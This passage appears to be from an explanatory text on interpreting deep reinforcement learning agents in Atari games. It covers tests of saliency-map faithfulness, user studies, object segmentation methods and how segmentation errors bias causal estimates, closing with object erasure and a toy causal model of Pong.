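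They are right about what is missing, though. For the earlier toy agent that relied mostly on the opponent's paddle, redrawing the ball higher reveals only the small direct effect of the ball's image on the network. It misses the larger effect the ball has in the game, where the opponent moves in response to the ball and the agent responds to the opponent.

The output may also respond differently to blurring the ball, which makes its position unclear, than to moving it. For example, if the policy moves down for any ball below a certain height, blurring the ball may change the action while moving it a little does not.

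When people interpret the maps, they correlate saliency with events in the game, such as by noticing that the tunnel was highlighted just after it formed or that close enemies are highlighted. These inferences failed when Atrey and colleagues tested them, even though each map may have measured direct effects correctly.

### Scrambling the network and restoring the pixels

A map is faithful if it measures those effects correctly, and researchers can test this without interpreting the map. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Maps from some methods used with image classifiers hardly changed.

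*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, applied the test to five saliency methods, using deep Q-learning agents for four games and 1,000 states per game. Most of the maps changed substantially. Maps made by blurring patches did not change much when only the output layer was randomized, although this layer has the most direct influence on the action. Covering the patches in black instead made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of the squared change over all actions, greatly reduced this insensitivity.

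A short calculation suggests why. Let $h$ be the last hidden layer, $W$ the output weights for $m$ actions, and $\Delta h$ the change that blurring causes in $h$. If the entries of $W$ are random and independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then the expected squared change in the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2 = m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$$

The patches that disturb the hidden layer most will still tend to score highest, whatever the weights. But the change for a single action also depends on the direction of $\Delta h$, so random weights alter it unpredictably.

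A map can pass this test because it depends on the learned weights and still rank the pixels wrongly, so Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that don't work at all.

The deletion and insertion tests that Zuo and colleagues applied to VisionMask do check the ranking. Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they consider deletion too similar to the way the maps are made. Starting from a fully hidden image, they restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, and measured the area under the resulting curve. They tracked both the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the general value of the state. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. For Ms. Pac-Man, some of the average results were:

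| Output and filling | Black patches | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

SARFA has the best advantage score when pixels are hidden with black. When they are hidden with noise, it has the worst, below even a map of random numbers. SARFA used black patches to make these maps. When the researchers switched it to blurring, its score with noise rose to 1.12, and its score with black dropped to about the level of the random map. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored higher on the advantage with noise than every method in the main comparison.

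Huber and colleagues had already tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that did well in this test. They conclude that no method fits every situation and that a map shows only how sensitive the agent is to one particular kind of change. For a causal explanation, this means that even the direct effect of a region depends on what replaces it.

They also found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the game's score as relevant, while maps from all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good clue to how well the game is going but gives little information about which way to move. Someone who sees the score highlighted in a saliency map should therefore first check whether the method separates the choice of action from the value of the state.

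Agreement with people about what is important doesn't show that a saliency map is faithful. If a policy relies on something odd, a faithful map should differ from what experts consider important. This limitation applies to the lane lines that Shi and colleagues marked by hand, and to other comparisons with human judgment or attention. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced SARFA, reports favourable automated tests in chess, and Huber and colleagues explain that these used the pieces that experts had marked as important. Saulières describes work that compares agents' maps with human visual attention and finds that they become more alike during training.

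### Do the maps help people predict an agent?

A faithful map is of little use if people can't draw correct conclusions from it. The best result comes from a study by Greydanus and colleagues in which one agent relied on planted hint pixels. Without maps, 21 of the 31 participants thought this agent mainly used the ball, and with maps, 21 named the hint pixels. For the normal agent, the number who named the ball fell from 13 to 10 with maps, probably because the maps also highlighted the paddle and bricks.

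In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) gave 40 participants a harder task, which was to predict a Ms. Pac-Man agent's next move. The participants watched clips of the agent that ended just before an important move. Before predicting the move, half of them saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the corresponding object saliency maps.

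The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. The results varied widely between clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would continue down. On another clip, the screenshot group did better. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the maps help when an agent acts differently from a person. That is plausible, but the evidence is a few clips chosen from ten after the results were known.

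In another task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could connect the maps with the game to some extent. They improved with practice, from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) measured how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a simple strategy game. They tested saliency maps and bars that showed which types of reward the agent expected. Only participants who received both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced saliency maps with reward bars because an earlier study had found the maps inadequate for explaining single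 decisions.

Far more evidence exists for image classifiers than for policies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which found no effect more often than a benefit. In some studies, the maps made people perform worse. They could also lead people to agree with a classifier when it was wrong. Explaining a policy is a different task, but there is little reason to expect better results when the action also depends on motion and future rewards.

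The question participants are asked makes a big difference. In the VisionMask study by Zuo and colleagues, people said yes or no to whether the map matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable. A map can do well on this question without being faithful. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the neglect of human evaluation a persistent problem and argues for measures with objective answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses such a measure, asking people to identify from a SARFA map, a video or a text which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent is pursuing.

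### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest explanations but can't establish them. Newer work supports this conclusion, although not everyone follows it. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses maps to argue that its agents focus on the right parts of the image. It also measures how well the highlighted pixels match the task-relevant regions, scoring its own agent 0.566 out of 1 and a competing one 0.463. This measure again compares the maps with the task, not with the policy.

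Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, repeat this conclusion and attribute the problem to a lack of ground truth, since nobody knows the inner workings of a trained network well enough to check a map against them. They note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, the agent with the planted pixels.

Their remedy is to test explanation methods on a system that is complex but fully known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software, including its processor, memory and graphics chip, so that it reproduces the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 games they tested. Because their version also provides gradients, they can use a method to identify which byte of memory is responsible for a pixel, then check the result against the known mechanism. So far, they have demonstrated this for the path from the joystick to the screen.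 However, a method that correctly explains the console could still fail on a policy network.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues. They studied Breakout agents from four training methods, ten agents per method, adding up the saliency within each object and averaging it over 50 images. The bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained by two forms of deep Q-learning, but about 20% in agents trained by A2C and a related method, PPO.

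Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The Q-learning agents lost nearly all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall, which had little saliency, did not measurably affect any of the agents. The difference in brick saliency also appeared with gradient and blurring maps.

The researchers found a similar match in a version of Pong with two balls. In each of 100 trials per agent, the agent could reach only one ball, and it usually went for the one with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents trained with a second ball that earned them nothing still paid attention to it and sometimes played it, a flaw the researchers might not have noticed from the scores.

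These results don't contradict the Amidar and Breakout experiments. Recolouring the bricks tests only whether an agent depends on how they look, which is a much weaker claim than that it aims at tunnels. The comparison also covers only two pairs of training methods in one game, so some other difference between Q-learning and the other methods could explain why its agents are fragile. Beylier and colleagues write that saliency alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they combine it with experiments on behaviour.

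Adding up saliency by object also requires knowing which pixels belong to which object. The researchers defined the objects in advance and left out images in which they overlapped. They call this dependence on labels a limitation, note that distances and speeds are harder to label than objects, and suggest using automatic segmentation.

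## Segmentation, from pixels to objects to variables

Many programs can do the automatic segmentation that Beylier and colleagues suggest, but their outputs differ, and some make poor variables for a causal model.

### Detection, semantic segmentation and instance segmentation

Object detection returns a bounding box and a category for each object. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, such as "ball", "paddle" or "background", but doesn't separate objects of the same category. Instance segmentation returns a separate mask for each object.

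| Method | Output for a Pong frame | Variables it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Three boxes with categories | Position and size of each object | Which pixels in the box belong to the object |
| Semantic segmentation | One ball region, one paddle region | Presence and total area of each category | Which paddle is which |
| Instance segmentation | Three masks | Position, size and shape of each object | Which mask continues which from frame to frame |

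If the two paddles in Pong are centred at heights 43.5 and 53.5, a single "paddle" region covering both has its centre at 48.5, where neither paddle is centred. This number would stay the same if the paddles swapped heights, even though the agent's situation would be different. One can tell the paddles apart by cutting the screen in half, but that wouldn't work for the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, which all move through the same maze.

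Boxes are enough to measure positions and speeds. Erasing or moving an object in the image requires a mask, because a box usually contains some background too.

### Templates and motion

The simplest way to find an object is template matching. One cuts out a small picture $T$ of the object, slides it over the frame $I$ and computes the mismatch at every position:

$$D(u,v) = \sum_{i,j} \left(I(u+i,\,v+j) - T(i,j)\right)^2$$

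The object is wherever $D$ is close to zero. Goel, Weng and Poupart (2018), in *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone has to make suitable templates by hand for each object in each environment. A careless template can also match the wrong things. For example, a two-by-two square of bright pixels matches the Pong ball, but also any spot inside an equally bright paddle. Adding a dark border to the template prevents this, but stops working when the ball touches the paddle.

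Goel and colleagues find objects by their motion instead, without templates or labels. Their network receives two consecutive frames and outputs 20 masks $M^{(k)}$, each with a movement $t_k$, plus a movement $c$ for the camera. Together these predict how far each pixel has moved:

$$F_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{20} M^{(k)}_{ij}\, t_k + c$$

The program uses these movements to shift the second frame back and compares the result with the first. When the ball has moved four columns to the right, the shifted frame matches the first only if some mask covers the ball and has that movement.

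This comparison alone doesn't determine the masks, because a mask value of 1 with a movement of 4 columns gives the same predicted motion as a mask value of 0.1 with a movement of 40. A penalty on mask size would favour the faint mask, so Goel and colleagues penalise the product of mask and movement, which is 4 in both cases.

They trained the network on 100,000 frames of random play and report that it generally picked out the moving objects. Its mistakes would cause different problems in a causal model:

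- In Breakout, it split the paddle into a left and a right part and ignored the middle, because a small movement of a plain paddle doesn't change the pixels at its centre. The two parts would become two variables that can't change separately, which Chalupka and colleagues rule out.
- In Space Invaders, it put many enemies on one mask because they move in formation. A model with one variable for the formation can't answer what the agent would have done if a single enemy had been missing.
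- In Beam Rider, it segmented light beams, which are only decoration, and ignored the much smaller enemies.

Objects that never move get no mask. Random play also misses later parts of a game, such as the second level of Q*bert, so Goel and colleagues kept training the segmentation while the agent learned to play.

### Slot-based models

Slot Attention and related models also learn without labels. They have a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers, that compete for locations in the image. In Slot Attention, the weights of all slots add up to 1 at each location, whereas in the attention layers described earlier, the weights of all locations add up to 1. So if one slot has a high weight at the ball's pixels, the other slots have low weights there. A decoder then reconstructs the image from the slots.

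The number of slots is hard to choose. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* that too many slots produce divisions with little structure, and too few make it impossible to reconstruct the image properly. They also write that slot-based models don't scale to complex real-world data. Small objects are also difficult for any model that learns by reconstructing images. A ball of four pixels fills about 0.06% of an 84 by 84 frame, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error.

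*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) compares two methods of this kind on seven Atari games. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the objects and reports few that aren't there. SPACE, an unsupervised method from 2020, averaged 31.5%, and only 10.7% on Pong. SPOC, a 2022 method from some of the *OCAtari* researchers, averaged 77.3%, and 87.4% on Pong. Even at these scores, SPOC misses or misplaces some objects in an ordinary game.

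### Reading positions from the screen or the console's memory

OCAtari is a software package that lists the objects in each frame of an Atari game, along with each object's category, position, width, height and colour. It can produce the list in two ways.

The vision extractor searches for known colours in the places where each object can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but the paddle always stays inside the playing field, so the extractor can tell them apart by position. The memory extractor reads the same information from the console's 128 bytes of memory. To find out what each byte holds, Delfosse and colleagues correlated the bytes with the positions that the vision extractor reported. They also intervened on the game state by changing one byte at a time and watching what moved on the screen. Some values need converting, such as the player's height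 in Kangaroo, which is stored as a category.

The researchers compared the two lists over 500 frames per agent and game, and counted an object as correct if both extractors placed its centre within five pixels. With the vision extractor as the reference, the memory extractor scored an F1 of 94.3% on Pong, 99.3% on Tennis and 87.4% on Ms. Pac-Man, and averaged 93.9% over the seven games. It was also about 50 times faster. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody labelled the frames by hand. The researchers also developed one extractor with the help of the other, so both could share an error.

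They also report intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, but doubt its value for small objects. If an extractor places a two-by-two-pixel ball one column too far right, the boxes share 2 pixels and together cover 6, which gives a score of 0.33. The same error for a paddle four pixels wide gives 0.6.

Some disagreements occur because the memory contains objects that the screen doesn't show. Ghosts blink, objects overlap, and some games stop drawing objects for a few frames after the player dies. Reading the memory is therefore useful for recovering the true game state. But the policy receives only images, so a ghost's position can't directly affect its action if the ghost appears in none of those images. The vision extractor's input is closer to the policy's, although the extractor uses the full colour frame and the standard network gets a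 smaller grey one.

### Segmentation guided by expected reward

All of these methods look for objects whether or not they matter for the task. *Critic Guided Segmentation of Rewarding Objects in First-Person Views* (Melnik, Harter and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for objects that increase the expected reward. Its example is Minecraft, where players chop down trees to collect wood.

They trained a value network, the critic, on recordings of human players. A second network then draws a mask $M$ on an image $A$ with a high value. The program swaps the masked pixels with those at the same place in an image $B$ with a low value. This produces $X$, which is $A$ without the masked content, and $Y$, which is $B$ with that content added. Apart from weights, the loss is

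$$L = (V_A - V_Y)^2 + (V_B - V_X)^2 + |M|$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate for each image. If the mask covers exactly the tree trunk, the high value moves to $Y$ along with the trunk and both squared terms are small. The last term keeps the mask from covering the whole image.

The masks overlapped the true tree trunks with an average intersection over union of 0.41, or 0.45 after a clean-up step. A mask made from a gradient saliency map scored 0.22, and one that covered the whole image scored 0.12.

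The masks show what predicts a human player's reward, which may differ from what a policy uses. Replacing the critic with the policy's own value estimate would solve only part of this problem, because an object can raise the value of a situation without affecting which action the policy chooses, as the crop pests did in the irrigation example. The method also puts all tree trunks on one mask. It would tend to miss threats, because it is designed to find things that raise the value.

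### General pretrained models

The Segment Anything models from Meta can segment objects in images they weren't trained on. The original model, from 2023, returns a mask for an object that the user marks with a click or a box. SAM 2, from 2024, can also follow the object through a video. With *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), the user can type a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" or mark an example, and the model returns a mask and an identity for every matching object. The latest release, *SAM 3.1*, adds a shared memory for tracking several objects jointly.

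SAM 3 predicts whether an object is in the frame separately from where it is, then multiplies the two scores. In Pong, a scoreboard digit might match the ball with a score of 0.9, but if the model gives only a 0.05 probability that the frame contains a ball, the final score is 0.045. This helps the model recognise that the ball is absent between points.

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier models on video games. Without any prompts, SAM roughly separated the objects in Hollow Knight, a game with detailed graphics, but the segments often didn't match meaningful objects or had the wrong scale. The researchers therefore marked the important objects by hand in six frames per Atari game and used SAM 2 or Cutie, another video segmentation model, to find them in the remaining frames.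 They also doubled the width and height of the frames, which helped with small objects such as the ball in Pong.

By the paper's own classification, the models consistently found all the objects that matter for decisions in 13 of 26 Atari games, including Pong and Seaquest but not Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. Cutie could lose the Pong paddle when it was partly off the screen and looked shorter than in the marked frames. Both models also had trouble with several identical objects.

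SAM 3 is designed to find every instance of a category, so it may handle identical objects better. The prompt "ball" may not work on a Pong screen, though, because the ball there is a small bright rectangle. Zhang and colleagues note that GroundingDINO, another model that takes text prompts, struggles with video game characters. Users of such models should check the masks on a sample of frames from their game.

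### From masks to variables in two Pong frames

A mask is still only a set of pixels. Suppose a segmenter returns the following masks for two consecutive frames that the agent receives, with columns counted from the left and heights from the bottom:

| Object | First frame | Second frame | Centre in second frame | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Columns 40–41, heights 38–39 | Columns 44–45, heights 40–41 | (44.5, 40.5) | (4, 2) |
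| Opponent's paddle | Columns 8–11, heights 38–45 | Columns 8–11, heights 40–47 | (9.5, 43.5) | (0, 2) |
| Agent's paddle | Columns 72–75, heights 50–57 | Columns 72–75, heights 50–57 | (73.5, 53.5) | (0, 0) |

The smallest mask is the ball, and the paddles are on different sides of the screen. Identifying objects in other games requires colour, shape or a category from the segmenter.

**Tracking** matches each mask in the second frame to the same object's mask in the first. The opponent's two masks share 24 of the 40 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.6, so they are easy to match. The ball's masks don't overlap because the ball moved further than its own width. A program that only compares overlaps would record that one ball vanished and another appeared. SAM 3 avoids this by predicting where each tracked object has moved and comparing that with the new detections. Detected objects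 without a match start new tracks, and SAM 3 suppresses tracks that match detections too rarely.

The average column and height of a mask's pixels give the object's position, and the number of pixels gives its size. The change in position from one frame to the next gives its velocity. The ball moves 4 columns right and 2 rows up per frame. At this velocity, it will touch the agent's paddle in 6.5 frames, when the ball's centre is at column 70.5 and height 53.5. The paddle's centre is already at that height, so staying still is a sensible action.

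There is no ball on the screen between points. If the program records its height as 0, a causal model will treat this as a ball at the bottom of the screen. A separate variable should record whether the ball is present, and its position and speed should be left empty when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues set an object's data to zero when the segmenter loses it, but they use 256 or 2,048 learned features per object, and a list of zeros is unlikely to be mistaken for a real position there.

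### How segmentation errors distort causal estimates

Speed is especially sensitive to segmentation errors. If the segmenter places the ball one pixel too high in the second frame, its measured upward speed is 3 instead of 2. The predicted height at the paddle rises from 53.5 to 61, which is above the paddle, so staying still would look like a mistake. If the random error in the ball's height has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the error in a speed computed from two frames has a standard deviation of 1.4. Fitting a line through all four frames reduces this to about 0.45, but gives the wrong speed if the ball bounced during those frames.

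**A ball that the segmenter misses.** Take the toy model in which the opponent's paddle follows the ball, $P := B + U_P$, so the true effect of the ball on the paddle is 1. Let the ball's height have a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 20, and let the segmenter miss it at random in a share $q$ of the frames and record 0. A linear regression then estimates the effect as

$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + q \cdot 42^2}$$

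If the segmenter misses the ball in a tenth of the frames, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.69. Leaving these frames out would avoid the error if the misses are random. They often won't be, because a small ball is hardest to detect when it touches a paddle, which is when its position matters most.

Zhang and colleagues simulated random misses in Boxing and Pong by setting object data to zero while the agents trained and played. The agents scored lower as misses became more frequent. The experiment didn't measure causal estimates, so it doesn't show how many misses would make an explanation unreliable.

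**An inaccurate position.** Suppose the agent follows only the ball, $T := B$, and ignores the opponent, whose distance from the ball has a standard deviation of 3. Someone fits a linear equation for $T$ to recorded play, with the measured heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle as inputs:

| Error in the ball's measured height (standard deviation) | Estimated effect of the ball | Estimated effect of the opponent's paddle |
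|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.72 |

When the ball's measured height has an error of 3 pixels, the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's true height as well as the measurement does, so the regression attributes half the effect to each. With an error of 5 pixels, the regression would suggest that the agent relies mostly on the opponent. Blüml and colleagues found that a real policy can have this flaw, so nobody would notice that the result was wrong. More data would not help, because the estimates converge to the same wrong values. Testing the policy on altered images avoids the problem because the experimenter then knows where the ball is.

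When one sprite covers another, the segmenter may return one mask for both, or the tracker may mix them up afterwards. For example, if two ghosts pass each other and the tracker swaps their labels, the record shows them meeting and turning back. A causal model fitted to such records could contain an arrow between the ghosts, although neither affected the other.

OCAtari has a setting that removes the score and similar displays from the object list. Delfosse and colleagues reason that agents should in principle be able to ignore these displays, but the Amidar agent that Atrey and colleagues tested played differently when the displayed score changed.

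Suppose each stretch of passage the agent covers adds 10 points to the score, and the agent's tendency to turn left rises by 0.02 per displayed point and depends on nothing else. A model that includes the covered passages but not the score will give each stretch an effect of 0.2. This is the correct total effect, because covering a stretch raises the score. The direct effect is zero, because painting another covered stretch on the screen without changing the score would not change the agent's behavior.

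If a model omits a common cause, its estimate is wrong in both senses. For the agent that follows only the ball, a model without the ball estimates the effect of the opponent's paddle as 0.98 instead of zero.

A policy may use the background, even when an object representation leaves it out. OCAtari counts the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as background, and Zhang and colleagues found that walls and tunnels don't fit their object representation either. The background can explain why the agent acted differently in two situations only if it changes between them, as the distant mountains do in the Enduro example.

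If a policy always takes the same action on the same input, one can detect some missing variables by searching the record for moments when all the listed object variables match but the actions differ. These moments mean that a variable is missing or that the measurements are too coarse. A saliency map can then suggest where to look, for instance if it is bright in a region that no mask covers. The search can miss a feature that always changes together with one of the listed objects.

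### The person's objects and the policy's

Even with perfect masks, we would not know whether the policy divides the scene in the same way. People and segmentation models can divide a scene in more than one sensible way. Carion and colleagues give the example of a mirror, which may or may not include its frame, and they accept several valid answers when they evaluate SAM 3.

Venkatesh and colleagues use a definition from developmental psychology, in which an object is whatever moves together when someone pushes it. Their model, SpelkeNet, predicts how the rest of a scene would move if one point in it were pushed. It repeats this for pushes in several directions and groups the pixels that move with the point. On 500 images labelled by this definition, with one point given on each object, its masks had an average overlap of 0.68 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for SAM 2. SAM often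 marked printed designs or parts of objects that can't move on their own. The two ways of dividing an image would give a causal model different variables, though neither is wrong.

A policy need not rely on the objects a segmenter finds or the variables derived from them. The tunnel in Breakout is a gap between bricks, so a segmenter that looks for objects may miss it, and Cutie treated the entire brick wall as one object. In the Pong network that Hausknecht and Stone examined, nearly all filters in the third layer responded to the ball and paddle together. If that network uses the distance between them, the ball's height and the paddle's height are still usable variables, but neither describes what the network computes.

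Recorded play may not be enough to determine which description is right. Suppose a policy uses only the top edge of the opponent's paddle. In the example above, a whole paddle is always eight pixels tall, so its top row is 3.5 pixels above its centre, and an explanation based on the centre predicts every action as well as one based on the top edge. The two explanations can predict different actions only when part of the paddle is off the screen or someone draws a paddle of a different length. Drawing a different paddle has the same weakness as hiding the opponent, because the policy was not trained on such images.

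## Removing, moving and modelling segmented objects

A segmenter's masks divide an image into objects. To find out how an action depends on an object, we can add up the saliency inside its mask, erase the object, move it, or fit equations that also predict how the other objects would respond. Each option gives more causal information than the one before but requires more knowledge of the game.

### Adding up saliency inside a mask

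Beylier and colleagues added up the saliency for each object to compare Breakout agents. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot policy that receives camera images, the state of the robot's arm and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements.

This policy is a vision-language-action model, a network trained first on images and text and then to reproduce recorded robot movements. It learned by imitation rather than trial and error. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* that imitation learning is now widely used for robots that handle objects. The policy still maps images to actions, so saliency maps and masks work as before. But it has no Q-values, and explaining why it came to depend on an object would require looking at the demonstrations instead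 of a reward.

Zhao and colleagues measure how much of the gradient falls on the object that the robot is supposed to handle:

$$S_{\text{grad}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} g(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{image}} g(p)}$$

Here $g(p)$ is the size of the gradient at pixel $p$. Computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate, so the method averages the planned movements into one vector $u$ and takes its length along its current direction, which is held fixed. As a result, the score can miss an object that affects only the direction of the arm's movement. If the arm is moving right and a cup's position determines only whether the arm also drifts up or down, a tiny change to the cup doesn't change the rightward movement, so the cup's gradient is zero.

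An object's share can also rise without any change in its influence. Suppose the object's gradients add up to 2 and those of the rest of the image add up to 18, so the object's share is 10%. If the gradients in the rest of the image halve, the object's share rises to about 18%, although the action depends on the object as much as before.

STAR modifies a trained policy while it runs by carrying information from earlier layers of the network into the last third. With this modification, the object's share of the gradient rose in all five groups of test tasks. The robot's success rate rose from 6.8% to 18.8% in the group with changed goals and by less than one percentage point in the group with altered objects, but it fell slightly in the other three. A larger share on the "right" object is therefore not a reliable sign of a better policy.

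Zhao and colleagues also replaced the object's pixels with the image's average colour and measured how much the policy's internal representation changed, relative to its original size. For comparison, they tried hiding the same number of scattered pixels and hiding a background rectangle of about the same area, and used whichever had the larger effect. In the original policy, hiding the object changed the representation by 0.056, 1.8 times as much as the comparison did. STAR raised these figures to 0.087 and 2.0 times. The ratios imply that the effect of hiding irrelevant pixels also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044, so most of the gain came from greater sensitivity to any change in the image.

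Chen and colleagues judge their saliency maps by eye, and describe those of their preferred design as cleaner and more localised. Adding up the saliency within each object would replace this impression with a number that could be averaged over many images. But that number would still be a saliency score, and wouldn't show what the policy would do if the object were somewhere else.

### Erasing an object

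Object saliency measures the effect of removing a whole object. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paint over an object $O$ with the background colour to get an altered image $s_O$, and compare the Q-values of the chosen action:

$$w_O = Q(s, a) - Q(s_O, a)$$

A positive $w_O$ means the agent expects less reward without the object, so the object is good for the agent, while a negative $w_O$ means the object is a threat. Most of the saliency scores described earlier lack this sign because they use squared or absolute changes.

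Standard Atari training counts every positive reward as +1, so the agent can't distinguish small rewards from large ones. Li and colleagues kept the relative sizes of the rewards so that the agent could assign different values to different objects. The calculation takes little computing power. They count two runs of the network per object, but the unaltered image needs to be run only once, so ten objects take eleven runs.

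They found the objects by template matching. On 100 hand-labelled images per game, the templates produced no false detections but missed 4% to 12% of the real objects, depending on the game. A missed object gets no score, which a reader could mistake for a score of zero.

Li and colleagues' main example comes from Ms. Pac-Man. Pac-Man is to the right of a ghost, and a human player would flee to the right, but the agent goes left. The object saliency map highlights a pellet on the far side of the ghost but not the ghost. They conclude that the agent moved toward the pellet without detecting the ghost. A second agent, which also receives the objects' locations as input, moves right, and its map highlights the ghost. The two agents chose the same action in 98% of 1,000 situations, and the examples come from the remaining 2%.

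The explanation is plausible, but the score measures how much the pellet adds to the value of going left, not whether the agent would have gone right without it. With invented Q-values, the two can come apart:

| Erased object | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Object saliency | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.5 | – | Left |
| Pellet | 4.0 | 4.5 | +1.0 | Right |
| Ghost | 8.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 | Left |

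The ghost has the larger score because it threatens the agent whichever way the agent moves, but only the pellet determines which action the agent chooses. The network outputs the Q-values of all actions at once, so anyone who computes object saliency can also record which objects change the chosen action.

The result of removing an object is more trustworthy if that object is sometimes absent during normal play. Pellets disappear when Pac-Man eats them, so the agent has already seen images with a pellet missing, but a screen without Pac-Man is new to it. The object also has to be removed from all four stacked frames, because otherwise the network still receives it in the older ones.

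In the prediction test by Iyer and colleagues, these maps did not help people predict the agent's behavior significantly better than plain screenshots did. Scoring whole objects instead of pixels was therefore not enough to make the agent much more predictable.

### Moving an object

Moving an object keeps everything the agent is used to on the screen. One cuts the object out along its mask, fills the hole with background and pastes the object elsewhere, shifting it equally in all four frames so that its speed stays the same. Repeating this for several distances shows the direction and size of the effect, whereas erasing the object gives only one number. For example, if a Pong agent stays still until the opponent's paddle is six pixels higher and then moves up, we know where the paddle would have had to be for the agent to act differently.

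The new position can still be unusual relative to the rest of the scene. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is nearly always close to the ball's height, so the agent has rarely seen a frame with the paddle at the top and the ball at the bottom, even though every object in it is familiar.

Editing an image shows only the direct effect of the edit, because the other objects stay where they were. Including their reactions requires changing the game and letting it continue. Two collections of modified Atari games make this easy. *HackAtari* (2024) can change the console's memory to freeze the opponent's paddle in Pong or make the ball drift in any direction. *JAXtari* (2026) can freeze the paddle too, as well as shift it sideways or make it move at random.

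These changes help distinguish between explanations. Shifting the opponent's paddle sideways should not hurt an agent that uses the paddle's height, because the height still follows the ball. If the agent plays worse, it probably depends on the paddle being in its usual column. Moving the paddle randomly separates its height from the ball's, so this should hurt an agent that relies on the paddle and help one that tracks the ball, since the opponent will miss more often. *JAXtari* can also hold the score at zero, which would test whether a Pong agent uses the score display as the Amidar agent did.

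### A causal model of Pong objects

A causal model predicts these reactions without playing the game again. Let $B$ be the height of the ball, $P$ the height of the opponent's paddle and $A$ the agent's action score, where a higher score means a stronger preference for moving up. With invented numbers, the equations are

$$P := 0.9B + U_P \qquad\qquad A := 0.2B + 0.7P$$

The first equation describes the game and the second describes the policy. In this example, the ball is at 40 and the paddle at 38, so the noise term $U_P$ is 38 − 36 = 2.

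| What changes | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Action score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 38 | 34.6 | – |
| Ball set to 50, paddle follows | 50 | 47 | 42.9 | +8.3 |
| Ball set to 50, paddle frozen | 50 | 38 | 36.6 | +2.0 |
| Paddle set to 48, ball left at 40 | 40 | 48 | 41.6 | +7.0 |

Raising the ball by one pixel has a total effect of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83 and a direct effect of 0.2. Predicting what the agent will do in an ordinary game requires the total effect, because the opponent will be moving as usual.

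The ball's direct effect is 0.2 when the paddle stops following it. The user can tell from this that the agent will respond to the ball only about a quarter as strongly against an opponent that behaves differently. The paddle's own effect of 0.7 shows that the problem comes from the paddle. If there were other objects on the screen, the ball's two effects alone would not show this.

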